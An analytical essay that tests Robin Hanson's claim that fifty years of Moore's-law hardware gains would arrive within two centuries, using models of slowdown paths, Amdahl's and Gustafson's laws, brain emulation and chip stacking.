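# Would fifty years of Moore's law arrive within two centuries if hardware progress slows?

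## Hanson's claim and the trend it starts from

In March 2013 the economist Robin Hanson published a short post, *Slowing Computer Gains*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that the benefits people get from better hardware would grow more slowly than before, but that their growth rate would fall by no more than a factor of four over the next half century. He concluded that whatever fifty more years of steady Moore's law would have made possible "is pretty likely to happen within 200 years."

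Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip, the tiny switches that make up its circuits, doubles about every two years. People also use the name loosely for any steady exponential gain in computing per dollar. The distinction matters here because by 2013 some but not all of the trends called Moore's law had broken.

### Moore's two forecasts

Gordon Moore ran research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), the article behind Moore's law. The article was mainly about cost. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. At any given time, then, there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and observed that it had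 been doubling roughly every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965, and 65,000 by 1975.

Moore had little evidence for his forecast. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, counts only four real data points on Moore's graph, for chips of 8, 16, 32 and 64 components from 1962 to 1965. Even so, Mollick (2006) found in a history of the law that the forecast held up well. The engineer Carver Mead later gave the law its name, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

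Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth into its sources to see how long it could last. The number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, which together make 640. The remaining factor of 100 came from clever design, mostly from wasting less of the chip's surface. Moore thought that better design could add at most another factor of four, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade. The two-year doubling turned out right, but according to Mollick, the slowdown came sooner than Moore had forecast because his reasoning relied on a new kind of memory chip that then failed in the market.

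So the "steady" rate that people now use as a yardstick is itself the result of a slowdown by a factor of two.

As the law spread, it came to cover more than component counts. Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, describes how readings of it moved from the cost of making chips to the performance of processors, the economics of computing and even social development. Three meanings matter for Hanson's claim:

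- **Transistor counts.** The number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This is closest to what Moore wrote.
- **Speed.** Computers get faster at a steady exponential rate. Mollick quotes a business journal's version, in which chip performance doubles every eighteen months.
- **Computing per dollar**, or price-performance. *Be Absolute For Death* gives the rule of thumb as twice the power at the same price, or the same power at half the cost, every 18 months.

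For decades it made little practical difference which of these a speaker meant, because the physics of small transistors let all three improve quickly together.

### Dennard scaling and the end of faster clocks

In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out what happens when a transistor shrinks and its operating voltage falls in the same proportion. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) sets out their rules, which engineers call Dennard scaling. From one generation of chips to the next, every length and the voltage typically shrank by a factor of about 1.4.

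Each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip of the same size. Each also switches in about 30 percent less time, so the chip's clock, the signal that paces its operations, can run 40 percent faster. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to its capacitance (roughly, how much charge it takes to raise the voltage) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and the squared voltage by a factor of 1.4 × 1.4, so the energy falls by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7. A transistor's power is this energy times the number of times it switches per second. Since it now switches 1.4 times as often, its power falls by a factor of 2.7 ÷ 1.4, to about half. The chip has twice as many transistors, each using half the power, so it gives off the same heat per square millimeter as before.

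Each generation of chips could therefore be twice as complex and run faster, at the same power and about the same cost. Moore had already noticed in 1965 that shrinking a circuit lets it run faster for the same power per unit area. The heat would otherwise have become unmanageable long ago, and the blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (The Shape of Code, 2026) argues that the trend could not have lasted for decades without this property.

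It ended because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor turns on at its threshold voltage, but a little current leaks through even when it is off, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier. According to the National Research Council, this leakage grows about tenfold each time the threshold drops by 100 millivolts. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, so for many generations the leakage was too small to matter. By the generation of chips labeled 90 nanometers, it had begun to add noticeably to the chip's total power. Designers then almost stopped lowering the threshold, and they also had to keep the supply voltage up so that the transistors stayed fast. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* adds a second obstacle, an insulating layer inside the transistor that had become about as thin as physics allows.

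A chip's power is proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. Once the voltage stopped falling, a faster clock meant a hotter chip, and air cooling can handle only about 130 watts. Chips were already closer to that limit because designers had raised clock speeds through the 1990s faster than Dennard's rules allowed, by having chips do less work in each clock cycle, and power had gradually risen even while the voltage was still falling.

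The National Research Council found that the performance of a single processor grew about 100-fold per decade before 2004, or a doubling every 18 months. From 2004 the committee saw, and forecast, only about one doubling per decade. (Its graph measures performance by clock rate, so it leaves out some gains from better design.) Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* compares a Pentium 4 from 2004 with a later desktop chip that had about 11 times as many transistors but a clock only marginally faster, at 4.4 gigahertz. Earlier forecasts had put desktop chips at around 30 gigahertz by 2010.

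The slowdown factor is the old rate of improvement divided by the current one. By clock speed alone, the factor had passed four before Hanson wrote his post, since a doubling every ten years is five times slower than one every two years and nearly seven times slower than one every 18 months. But transistor counts kept rising exponentially after 2004, and chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Such a chip can do far more in total than its predecessor, but only if programmers can split the work among the cores, and Hanson's argument starts from that condition.

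### The argument of the post

Hanson wrote *Slowing Computer Gains* partly to criticize science journalism, which he thought focused on quantum computing and neglected changes that would come much sooner. His argument has four steps.

1. The parts keep improving. Hanson expected "continued steady gains at the lowest levels," meaning that manufacturers would go on making more, smaller and faster logic gates, the elementary circuits that combine bits.
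2. Each revolution in hardware reduces what users get out of better parts. Hanson's term for what users get is effective gains. He named three revolutions. Parallel chips were already forcing programmers to write software that is harder to write. Stacked chips, with layers of circuitry on top of one another, would follow within about a decade and would require programmers to keep memory close to the processor that uses it. Reversible computing would come somewhere between 2030 and 2035, when the energy of a gate operation nears the thermodynamic minimum for erasing a bit. After that, energy per operation can fall further only in designs that rarely erase bits, and those save energy by running their gates more slowly. Some of each improvement in the parts would then go into slower running and only the rest into more operations.
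3. The effective rate therefore falls in discrete steps, and the total slowdown over the next half century is at most a factor of four.
4. So fifty years' worth of steady progress takes at most about 4 × 50 = 200 years.

The hardware gains expected by 2063 under steady progress should arrive by about 2213. Hanson "doubted" that progress would slow by more than a factor of four, and he called the conclusion only "pretty likely."

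Hanson made a separate, more optimistic estimate for brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy as software. He doubted that the relevant rate would slow by much more than a factor of two, so by the same arithmetic fifty years of progress would take about a hundred. The brain already works in parallel, with memory spread alongside the processing, so an emulation should run on parallel or stacked chips with little difficulty. In an interview that Afflictor reposted, Hanson called emulations "very parallel programs" and inferred that running one twice as fast should cost twice as much.

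The emulation figure is also the only hint of how Hanson arrived at four. If emulations avoid most of the slowdown from the first two revolutions, then most of their factor of two presumably comes from reversible computing, and the other factor of two, for ordinary software, comes from parallel and stacked chips together. This breakdown is inferred, because Hanson put no number on any single revolution. The post is an informal argument of a few hundred words, with no model behind the factor of four. Hanson cited no measurement of how much parallel programming had already slowed progress, and gave no range for the total. When Moore made his 1975 forecast, he also asked which sources of progress would run out, but he had first measured how much each had contributed.

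Parallel chips had arrived years before 2013, and Hanson did not make clear whether his factor of four is measured from the older, faster rate or from the already reduced rate at the time of writing. The second reading allows much slower future progress than the first. The first step of his argument, on which all the others depend, is also an assumption. One commenter on the Overcoming Bias post objected to it, saying that shrinking transistors had made each one cheaper to produce but stacking them in layers does not. If the commenter is right, the parts may stop getting cheaper, and the rate at which users benefit could fall by more than any allowance for awkward software would suggest.

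### How large a fifty-year gain is

Hanson gave no doubling time, so the size of the gain he meant depends on which version of Moore's law a reader has in mind. The natural baseline is Moore's own 1975 figure, a doubling every two years. Fifty years at that rate from 2013, called the steady trajectory here, makes 25 doublings. Brooks calculates this as a factor of 33,554,432, so computing increases about 34 million times, or by seven and a half orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

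Shrinking components could not produce 25 doublings on its own. Because components lie on a flat surface, doubling their number 25 times requires each one to become about 5,800 times smaller in both length and width, as Brooks also calculates. Leading chips around 2013 were labeled 22 nanometers, and a 5,800th of that is about 0.004 nanometers, a small fraction of the width of a silicon atom. Nearly all of the progress on the steady trajectory would have to come from other sources, such as stacking, new devices, better designs or cheaper manufacturing.

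The total is also very sensitive to the doubling time. With the popular figure of 18 months instead of two years, fifty years contains 33.3 doublings and the gain is a little over 10 billion times, more than 300 times the baseline. The blog post *Moore's Law, past and future* (Soft Machines) fits a doubling time of 2.2 years to transistor density on chips from 1994 to 2002. At that pace, fifty years would bring a gain of about 7 million times, a fifth of the baseline.

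Hanson's figure of 200 years holds whether a doubling takes two years or 18 months, as long as the fourfold slowdown is applied to the same doubling time used to calculate the total gain. With a two-year doubling time, fifty years of Moore's law is 25 doublings, which take 200 years when slowed to eight years each. With an 18-month doubling time, it is 33.3 doublings, which also take 200 years when slowed to six years each. But someone who expects the 10-billion-fold gain from those 33.3 doublings, and applies the slowdown to a two-year doubling time, would have to wait about 267 years.

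## What a slowdown of four does and does not guarantee

Fifty years of progress would take two hundred years if the rate dropped at once to a quarter of its old value and stayed there. Hanson instead expected the rate to fall in steps, some of them decades away, and he put a limit only on how far it would fall in the first fifty years. Whether the gains of fifty years at the old rate arrive by 2213 therefore depends on how the rate changes over the whole two centuries.

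### Counting in equivalent years

A year of progress at half the old rate brings as much as six months at the old rate. Adding up all the years in this way gives a total in equivalent years, the years of progress at the old steady rate that would produce the same gain. If r(t) is the rate t years after 2013, in doublings per year, and r₀ is the old rate, then the equivalent years after T calendar years are

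E(T) = ∫₀ᵀ r(t)/r₀ dt

The old rate is one doubling every two years, so r₀ is one half, and r(t)/r₀ is one divided by the slowdown factor. Two equivalent years make one doubling, so fifty make the 25 doublings of the steady trajectory. The order of fast and slow years does not affect the total. Hanson's conclusion holds if E(200) is at least 50, which means that the rate over the two centuries averages at least a quarter of the old one.

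Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a similar unit to measure accelerating progress. They think there is about a 60 percent chance that AI able to automate AI research would produce more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in one year.

The table gives the result for nine paths that a slowdown could take from 2013.

| Path of the rate | Slowdown factor at year 50 | Equivalent years by year 50 | Calendar years to reach 50 equivalent years |
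|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter speed from the start | 4 | 12.5 | 200 |
| Half speed for 20 years, then quarter speed | 4 | 17.5 | 180 |
| Linear fall to quarter speed over 50 years, then constant | 4 | 31.3 | 125 |
| Each doubling takes 10% longer than the last | 3.5 | 26.3 | 197 |
| Each doubling takes 12% longer than the last | 3.9 | 24.4 | 267 |
| Each doubling takes 15% longer than the last | 4.7 | 22.3 | 426 |
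| Rate halves every 35.4 years | 2.7 | 31.9 | 200 |
| Rate halves every 34 years | 2.8 | 31.4 | never |
| Rate halves every 25 years | 4 | 27.1 | never |

Half speed for 20 years followed by quarter speed is closest to Hanson's story, with the second drop representing reversible computing. The first 20 years bring 10 years of full-speed progress, and the remaining 40 take 160 years at quarter speed. Progress therefore reaches the target after 180 years, in 2193.

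The delay is much shorter if the rate falls linearly to a quarter of its old value over the first fifty years and then stays there. The rate averages 62.5 percent of its old value during the fall, which produces 31.25 years' worth of progress at the old rate. The remaining 18.75 years' worth takes another 75 years at quarter speed, for a total of 125 years.

If each doubling takes a fixed percentage longer than the last, the doubling times form a geometric series. If the first doubling takes two years and each one after it takes 10 percent longer, 25 doublings take 2 × (1.1²⁵ − 1) ÷ 0.1, or about 197 years. The total is very sensitive to the percentage, because the increase compounds 24 times. At 5 percent, 25 doublings take about 95 years, and at 15 percent, about 426.

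If the rate of progress halves every h years, T years bring the equivalent of (h ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h)) years of Moore's law. This total never exceeds h ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44 times the halving time, however long progress continues. With a halving time of 35.4 years, the total just reaches 50 at year 200. If the halving time is shorter than 34.7 years, the total never reaches 50.

These paths also differ in how much they delay near and distant targets. At a constant quarter speed, everything takes four times as long. With the linear fall, gains that would take ten years at the original pace arrive less than a year late, and gains that would take 25 years arrive after 33. The second half of the target then takes another 92 years. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modeled AI progress with computing growing more slowly after about 2028.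 They also found longer delays for more distant milestones, because a smaller share of the progress toward them fell in the fast years.

### From a fifty-year bound to a two-hundred-year conclusion

Hanson's limit on the slowdown applies only until 2063, but he draws a conclusion about progress through 2213. His post includes no argument about the 150 years in between, when most of the progress may have to occur.

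If the slowdown factor never exceeds four in the first fifty years, those years bring at least 12.5 years' worth of Moore's law progress, which is 6.25 doublings, or a gain of about 76 times. In the worst case, the other 37.5 years' worth, three quarters of the target, must come after 2063, and the bound does not guarantee that it will.

How slow the later years can be depends on how much progress was made in the first fifty. If the rate dropped to a quarter of the old one immediately, it must also average a quarter over the remaining 150 years, and any further slowdown that a later speed-up does not offset pushes the target past 2213. If the rate instead fell linearly to a quarter by 2063, only 18.75 years' worth of progress at the old rate remains to be made in those 150 years, so the rate can average as little as one eighth of the old one, which is half its 2063 level.

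Some paths stay within Hanson's limit for fifty years and still miss the two-century deadline. If each doubling takes 12 percent longer than the last, the slowdown factor is 3.9 in 2063, but reaching the target takes 267 years. If the rate of progress instead halves every 25 years, the slowdown factor is exactly four in 2063. Progress by then amounts to 27 equivalent years, more than twice as many as after an immediate drop to quarter speed, but the total never passes 36 equivalent years, or 18 doublings. Computing would improve by a factor of at most about 270,000, less than one percent of the gain on the steady trajectory.

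In the post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicted that the rate of gains would fall in steps "over the next century or so." His factor of four covers only the half century to 2063, and he did not expect the slowing to end then. If the rate runs at half speed for 20 years and then at quarter speed, the target takes 180 years. If one more revolution in hardware halves the rate again in 2113, it would take 260.

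Hanson did not spell out the missing step, but there is a reasonable case for it. In his account, each revolution places a lasting burden on users but does not set off a continuing decline. Reversible computing forces a split between slower gates and more operations. If that split stays fixed and the parts keep improving at a constant rate, users' gains also continue at a constant rate. The only later revolution Hanson named is quantum computing, which he placed much further in the future, first as special processors inside ordinary machines and later still as fully quantum computers. If it brings no further slowdown, gains continue at no less than a quarter of the old rate, and fifty years of Moore's law arrive within 200 years.

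Hanson expected "steady gains" in the parts. If that means the old rate of doubling every two years, and users get only a quarter of that rate, then 25 doublings for users require 100 doublings in the parts. That is an improvement of about 10³⁰ times, compared with 34 million times over fifty years. If the parts improve more slowly, users must receive a larger share of each gain to get their 25 doublings within two hundred years. Relying on steady gains in the parts therefore means assuming they will last two hundred years, when physical limits already make them doubtful over fifty.

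Progress can also speed up. In *Keynote Transcript*, Moore (2003) noted that the time between generations of chips had recently shortened from three years to two, and was surprised that the curve was accelerating when it should have been rounding off. Such a speed-up helps a lot once progress is slow. If progress dropped immediately to a quarter of its old rate, a single decade back at the old rate would bring the target forward by 30 years.

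Forecasts based on an estimated average rate also become less reliable over longer horizons. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modeled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by its average trend plus a random shock whose effect persists. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m past yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead is proportional to τ + τ²/m. The first term comes from the accumulated shocks, and the second from error in the estimated trend, which matters more at longer horizons.

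With fifty years of past data, this expression equals 100 at a horizon of fifty years and 1,000 at two hundred, so the typical error is about three times as large. Using the noise that Farmer and Lafond measured in 38 years of transistor prices, the formula gives a typical error of about 4 doublings after fifty years and about 13 after two hundred, which is about half of the 25 doublings at stake. This probably understates the uncertainty, because their main tests went no further than 20 years ahead and the model assumes that the underlying trend never changes, whereas a lasting slowdown would change it. In a footnote, Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over fifty years or less. They cite evidence that computing improved faster than exponentially over longer periods, so the past departures from the trend were not all toward slower progress.

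### When a slowdown becomes a ceiling

A slower but constant rate can only delay the target. If no doubling takes more than eight years, 25 doublings take at most 200 years, and if none takes more than 80 years, they take at most 2,000. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper about AI systems that improve their successors, gives the general form of this sum. If A is the current level and f(A) is how fast A grows at that level, the time to reach the target is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to the target. The integral is finite if f(A) stays above some positive minimum all the way to the target.

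A rate that keeps falling can lead either way. Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, studied a family of paths on which the growth rate shrinks toward zero while the level still grows without limit. Their condition is that the growth rate declines at a speed proportional to the growth rate itself, so the decline slows down as growth does. The level then follows

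x(t) = x₀(1 + αβt)^(1/β)

where x₀ is the starting level, α is the initial growth rate and β is what they call the damping coefficient. At β = 0 growth is exponential, at β = 1 the level rises by the same absolute amount every year, and as β goes to infinity growth stops altogether. One of their examples is an economy where research gets harder and the number of researchers no longer grows.

The path on which each doubling takes 10 percent longer than the last belongs to this family, with β of about 0.14. Computing improves roughly as (1 + t/20) to the power 7.3. By the 25th doubling the slowdown factor is nearly ten, but more doublings always follow. A β of 0.14 is low by the standards of economic growth. Groth and colleagues fitted their formula to postwar income per person in a sample of rich countries and found values of β from 0.17 for the United Kingdom to 1.43 for Germany. National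 income is at best a loose analogy for computer chips, but with the British figure, 25 doublings would take about 288 years.

*Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022) proposes a replacement for the law with an even gentler decline, in which the logarithm of transistor density grows in proportion to t/ln t, with t counted in years from 1943. The rate of growth keeps falling on this curve too, and again the level has no upper limit. Measured against its own rate in 2013, the curve reaches 50 equivalent years after between 52 and 53 years, so the slowdown would hardly matter. It is hard to rely heavily on this result, because Zhang gives doubling times of one year in Moore's first forecast, two years in the second and more than three years now, but on the proposed curve the doubling time would have grown by only about a quarter between 1965 and 2022.

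If the rate of progress halves every 34.7 years, the first few decades look similar to those on a path where each doubling takes 10 percent longer than the last. When doublings lengthen by 10 percent, each one cuts the current rate by the same percentage, so no number of doublings brings it to zero. When the rate halves every 34.7 years, each doubling cuts it by 4 percent of the original rate, so 25 doublings would bring it to zero. Progress on this path therefore approaches 25 doublings but never reaches them.

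Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling to their model of AI software in a similar way. Without the ceiling, each doubling takes a fixed multiple of the time the previous one took. To add it, they lower the returns to research by the same amount at every doubling until the returns reach zero. They put the ceiling between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point, and say this distance is especially uncertain.

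For computer hardware, the number of doublings possible before progress reaches a limit would matter more than how quickly they happen. Suppose the rate of doubling falls linearly to a quarter of its initial value over fifty years and then holds steady until some limit stops all progress at 20 doublings, a gain of about a million times. Computing would reach that limit after 85 years, without having slowed by more than a factor of four before then, and would stay at 3 percent of the target forever.

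A smoother ceiling gives little more warning. The standard example is logistic growth, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also uses. Growth starts out exponential and slows near the ceiling. The growth rate equals the original rate times (1 − A/K), where A is the current level and K is the ceiling. When A is an eighth of K, three doublings below the ceiling, the rate has fallen by only an eighth. It falls to a quarter of the original only when A reaches 75 percent of K, with less than half a doubling left. So someone who watches only the slowdown factor could see nothing alarming until almost all the possible progress has happened.

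A single recent measurement does not show which kind of path hardware is on. About a decade after Hanson's post, Intel's chief executive Pat Gelsinger said that transistor counts were doubling closer to every three years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence*. That is a slowdown factor of 1.5. If we treat this as the rate of progress ten years after 2013, it fits several paths. If every doubling takes three years, the target takes 75 years. If each doubling instead takes 10 percent longer than the last, the doubling time also passes three years about a decade in, but the target takes 197 years. The measurement fits equally well with a rate that halves roughly every 17 years, in which case computing never improves by much more than 5,000 times. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the same point about accelerating growth,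 arguing that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, returns measured over a limited period cannot establish whether growth will run away.

In 2003, Moore told an audience of chip designers that the limits ahead were not "an abrupt wall" and that progress would degrade gracefully. That is reassuring for someone planning the next few products, but much less so over two centuries. If the rate of progress abruptly falls to a quarter and then holds steady, hardware still reaches the target by 2213, but if the rate declines gradually, halving every 25 years, it never does.

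### The twofold estimate for brain emulation

Hanson's estimate for brain emulation, a slowdown of not "much more than a factor of two," does better on the same test. If the rate halves immediately and stays there, the target arrives after 100 years, in 2113. If the rate falls linearly to half over fifty years and then holds, the first fifty years bring 37.5 equivalent years and the target arrives after 75. Hanson's wording allows a slowdown somewhat greater than two, and an immediate slowdown of 2.5 would mean 125 years.

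This conclusion also extends past the period that the bound covers, but by fifty years instead of 150. If the slowdown never exceeds a factor of two before 2063, hardware is guaranteed to make at least 25 equivalent years of progress by then, which is half the target and a gain of about 5,800 times. If the rate falls linearly to half speed by 2063, it could average just a quarter of the old rate from then until 2113 and still reach the target on time.

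Hardware progress could reach the target even if its rate never stopped falling. Suppose the rate halves every fifty years, so that the slowdown is exactly two in 2063 and four in 2113. The total then approaches 72 equivalent years, passing 50 after about 85 calendar years. On the matching path for ordinary software, the slowdown reaches four in 2063 and the rate keeps halving every 25 years, so the total approaches only 36. The emulation estimate would still fail if progress halted abruptly soon after 2063, but not if the rate kept halving every fifty years.

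The hundred years apply only to the computers. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson lists three technologies that emulation needs, including cheap, fast parallel computers and detailed scanning of individual brains. He thinks all three might plausibly be good enough within roughly a century. If scanning takes longer, faster hardware will not bring emulations any sooner. However, an emulation may not need the full 34-million-fold gain. If 10,000 times the computing of 2013 were enough, hardware progressing at half speed would reach that level in about 53 years.

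## Why useful gains can slow while chips keep improving

Hanson's factor of four is based on a gap between how fast manufacturers improve the parts of a chip and how fast users get more done. Since clock speeds stalled around 2004, the gap has depended mostly on how well programs can use many processors at once.

Suppose the parts still double every two years, and each doubling makes a user's work g times faster. The speed of that work then doubles log₂(g) times every two years, so useful gains slow by a factor of 1/log₂(g). If g is two, the factor is one and there is no slowdown. With a slowdown factor of four, each doubling of the parts makes work only 19 percent faster.

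### Amdahl's law

The IBM engineer Gene Amdahl (1967) argued against building computers out of many processors. He estimated that data management housekeeping made up about 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary production runs, a share that had barely changed in ten years. This work seemed to be sequential, with each step waiting for the one before. A special-purpose machine might halve it, but even then extra processors could raise throughput by no more than five to seven times. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves at nearly the same pace. After 2004, sequential processing no longer improved at that pace.

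His paper has no equations, but engineers now express the argument as Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work, measured by its running time on one processor, that can run in parallel, and n is the number of processors. If a job takes 100 minutes on one processor and p = 0.95, the serial part takes 5 minutes however many processors are used. The whole job takes about 6.5 minutes on 64 processors and about 5.7 on 128, so doubling the processors saves about 45 seconds and makes the job 13 percent faster. At p = 0.9999, the same doubling makes it 99 percent faster.

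| Step in number of processors | Gain at p = 0.95 | Slowdown factor | Gain at p = 0.9999 | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 54% | 1.6 | 99.8% | 1.0 |
| 64 to 128 | 13% | 5.7 | 99% | 1.01 |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | 0.9% | 76 | 83% | 1.15 |
| 65,536 to 131,072 | 0.01% | 4,800 | 7% | 10 |

The program with p = 0.9999 runs into the same problem later. Its slowdown factor passes four at roughly 21,000 processors, against about 41 for the program with p = 0.95, and both factors keep rising after that. If all 25 doublings of the steady trajectory came as extra processors, the program with p = 0.95 would run 20 times faster and the one with p = 0.9999 about 10,000 times faster, compared with 34 million times on the steady trajectory. For a job of fixed size, the speedup from parallel hardware has a ceiling, so Hanson's estimate of a limited slowdown holds only if something keeps the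 serial share falling.

### Larger problems on larger machines

The usual answer to Amdahl's law comes from John Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988). His group at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Serial work took 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the time, which under Amdahl's formula allows speedups of only about 110 to 200. The group reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

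They got there by enlarging the problem along with the machine. People who receive a more powerful computer usually choose a finer grid or more time steps, and keep the running time about the same. The parallel work then grows in proportion to the number of processors, while serial work such as loading the program hardly grows at all. Gustafson credited a Sandia colleague, E. Barsis, with the formula that follows from this:

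scaled speedup = s + (1 − s) × n

where s is the serial share of the running time on the parallel machine. With s at 1 percent and 1,024 processors, the scaled speedup is 1,014. Amdahl's formula with a serial share of 1 percent gives 91.

*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that the two results look contradictory only because they use different measures of the serial share. Suppose ten processors finish a run in one hour, spending 60 percent of that time on serial work and 40 percent on parallel work. Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 4.6. A single processor would need 0.6 hours for the serial part and 4 hours for the parallel part, so the serial share by Amdahl's measure is 13 percent, and Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6. In the Sandia runs, the serial share by Amdahl's measure had fallen below one part in 100,000. Gustafson's result is therefore consistent with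 Amdahl's law, and it shows that users can often get past the law's ceiling by running larger problems.

This works only if the serial part does not grow with the problem, or grows slowly enough to ignore, as HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) notes. It also helps only people who have a use for solving larger problems, such as weather forecasters. In *Q&A* (Zewe 2022), Neil Thompson of MIT said that the computing behind weather models had grown a trillionfold, and that users had to keep redesigning their algorithms to exploit each 10- or 100-fold jump. Someone waiting for an ordinary office program to respond just wants the same job done sooner.

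The value of computing can grow much more slowly than the number of operations. In the work Thompson described, ten times more computing improved three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree. Forecasters would have met the same diminishing returns under steady Moore's law, so those returns don't count toward Hanson's slowdown. His slowdown does include the extra labor of writing parallel programs, but how much that labor costs was unclear when he wrote. A commenter on Overcoming Bias asked for a good source showing that parallel computing would slow economic gains, and called the material found so far "pretty ambiguous."

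### Brain emulations and neural networks

An emulation would advance in small steps of simulated time. The steps must run in order, but within each one the computer can update all the neurons at once, because each neuron's new state depends on signals that have already arrived. A brain has tens of billions of neurons, so p, the fraction of the work that can run in parallel, is very close to one, and extra processors should keep speeding up the emulation long after they have stopped helping most other software.

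That supports Hanson's lower figure for emulation, but a single brain is a problem of fixed size, so Amdahl's law limits how much faster extra processors can run it. The processors have to exchange signals after every step, and with enough of them the exchange takes longer than updating the emulation. Hanson's rule that an emulation running twice as fast should cost twice as much can hold only up to that point. Separate emulations don't need to coordinate from step to step, so running more of them at the same speed avoids the problem. The estimate is therefore more reliable for the number of emulations a given budget can run than for the speed of the fastest one.

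Artificial neural networks have much the same structure. They mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and a chip can compute each entry of the result separately. Developers also split the training examples among many processors and enlarge the network as their machines grow, just as the Sandia group enlarged its grids. Some work remains serial, because the layers of a network run in order and most language models produce each word only after the one before it. A person waiting for one long answer therefore gains less from extra processors than a company that answers millions of people at once.

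Moving data can limit these programs well before serial work does. In *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, Tingbo He (2026) attributes more than 80 percent of a large AI cluster's energy use to moving data and more than 70 percent of the system's cost to storing it. She runs the chip business of Huawei, a Chinese company that sells stacking as a remedy.

### Why data must sit near the processor

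To send a bit along a wire, a circuit has to charge the wire, and a longer wire takes more energy and time to charge. According to *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (Tingbo He, 2026), most of a chip's energy now goes to moving bits rather than computing with them.

Geometry also limits how quickly data can reach the processor. In a typical AI chip, the processor lies flat beside high-bandwidth memory, which is a stack of memory chips, and all data from that memory must cross the processor's edge. If designers double the length of each side, the processor has four times the area for computing but only twice the edge, so each unit of computing gets half as much data. Memory on top of the processor can connect through the whole surface, which grows as fast as the computing does.

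To benefit, programmers have to divide up the data as well as the work, which causes Hanson's second slowdown. This is fairly easy for neural networks, because their tables of numbers split into regular blocks that are used in an order known in advance. An emulation could store each neuron's connections next to the processor that updates the neuron, though signals between distant regions would still have to travel. A program gains much less if it follows links between records and has to reach each record to find out where the next one is.

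### How far stacking has got

Hanson expected stacked chips within about a decade, and was right about memory. Makers of flash memory, which keeps data without power, already build it in many layers. Since 2021, AMD has sold processors with extra cache, a small fast memory, stacked on them, according to Caixin Global (2026). Stacking logic on logic is harder because both layers give off heat. Intel's stacked processor, Lakefield, failed commercially because of heat and cost, according to Caixin Global.

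In 2026 Huawei released the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone processor with circuits folded into two layers. *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) calls it the first commercial test of the company's approach. Density rose from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimeter without a finer manufacturing process, an increase that Huawei estimates would have taken three years of ordinary shrinking. Wires in a representative core became about 30 percent shorter. So far, however, Huawei has folded only selected paths, and a teardown reported in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) found mostly cache and input-output circuits on the lower layer.

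The gains differ by type of work in the way Hanson's argument implies. *Huawei's "Chip Queen" Explains Why Her Chip Overtaking Plan Can Succeed* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) gives Huawei's figures for how much less power each processing unit in the new chip needs to match the old chip's performance. The neural-network processor needs 66 percent less and the graphics processor 58 percent less. The main processor's fast cores, which do more serial work, need 41 percent less on Huawei's internal test and only 23 percent less on Geekbench, a public benchmark.

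Parallel units gain more partly because designers can use the additional transistors to build more of them and run each at a lower voltage. The neural-network processor went from 0.85 volts to 0.7. Since power varies with the square of the voltage, that change alone cuts power by about a third. Heat remains a constraint. In the chip's signal processor, power fell by 25 percent but area fell by 40 percent, so heat per unit of area rose by about a quarter. Huawei says a redesign for 2027 brings heat per unit of area below that of the flat version.

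Stacking individual transistors is further off. In a complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, the two types of transistor that logic circuits need sit one above the other instead of side by side. *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026), a Chinese news report by 快科技, says that the head of imec, a Belgian chip research center, now expects commercial use in 2036. Half a year earlier, imec had given a date around 2033. The report also says that transistor spacing will stop shrinking at about 42 nanometers around 2030, so the delay falls in the years when manufacturers will most need another source of density. Wang (2026), in *Samsung pushes vertical transistor design as chip scaling hits limits*, describes Samsung's stacked transistor as a research milestone. IBM is more optimistic. Chen (2026), in *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier with 3D nanostack transistor platform*, reports that IBM showed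 a stacked design in June 2026 that it says opens at least a decade of further scaling. IBM hopes for mass production within five years at the earliest. As of late November 2026, no company had announced a production schedule for CFETs.

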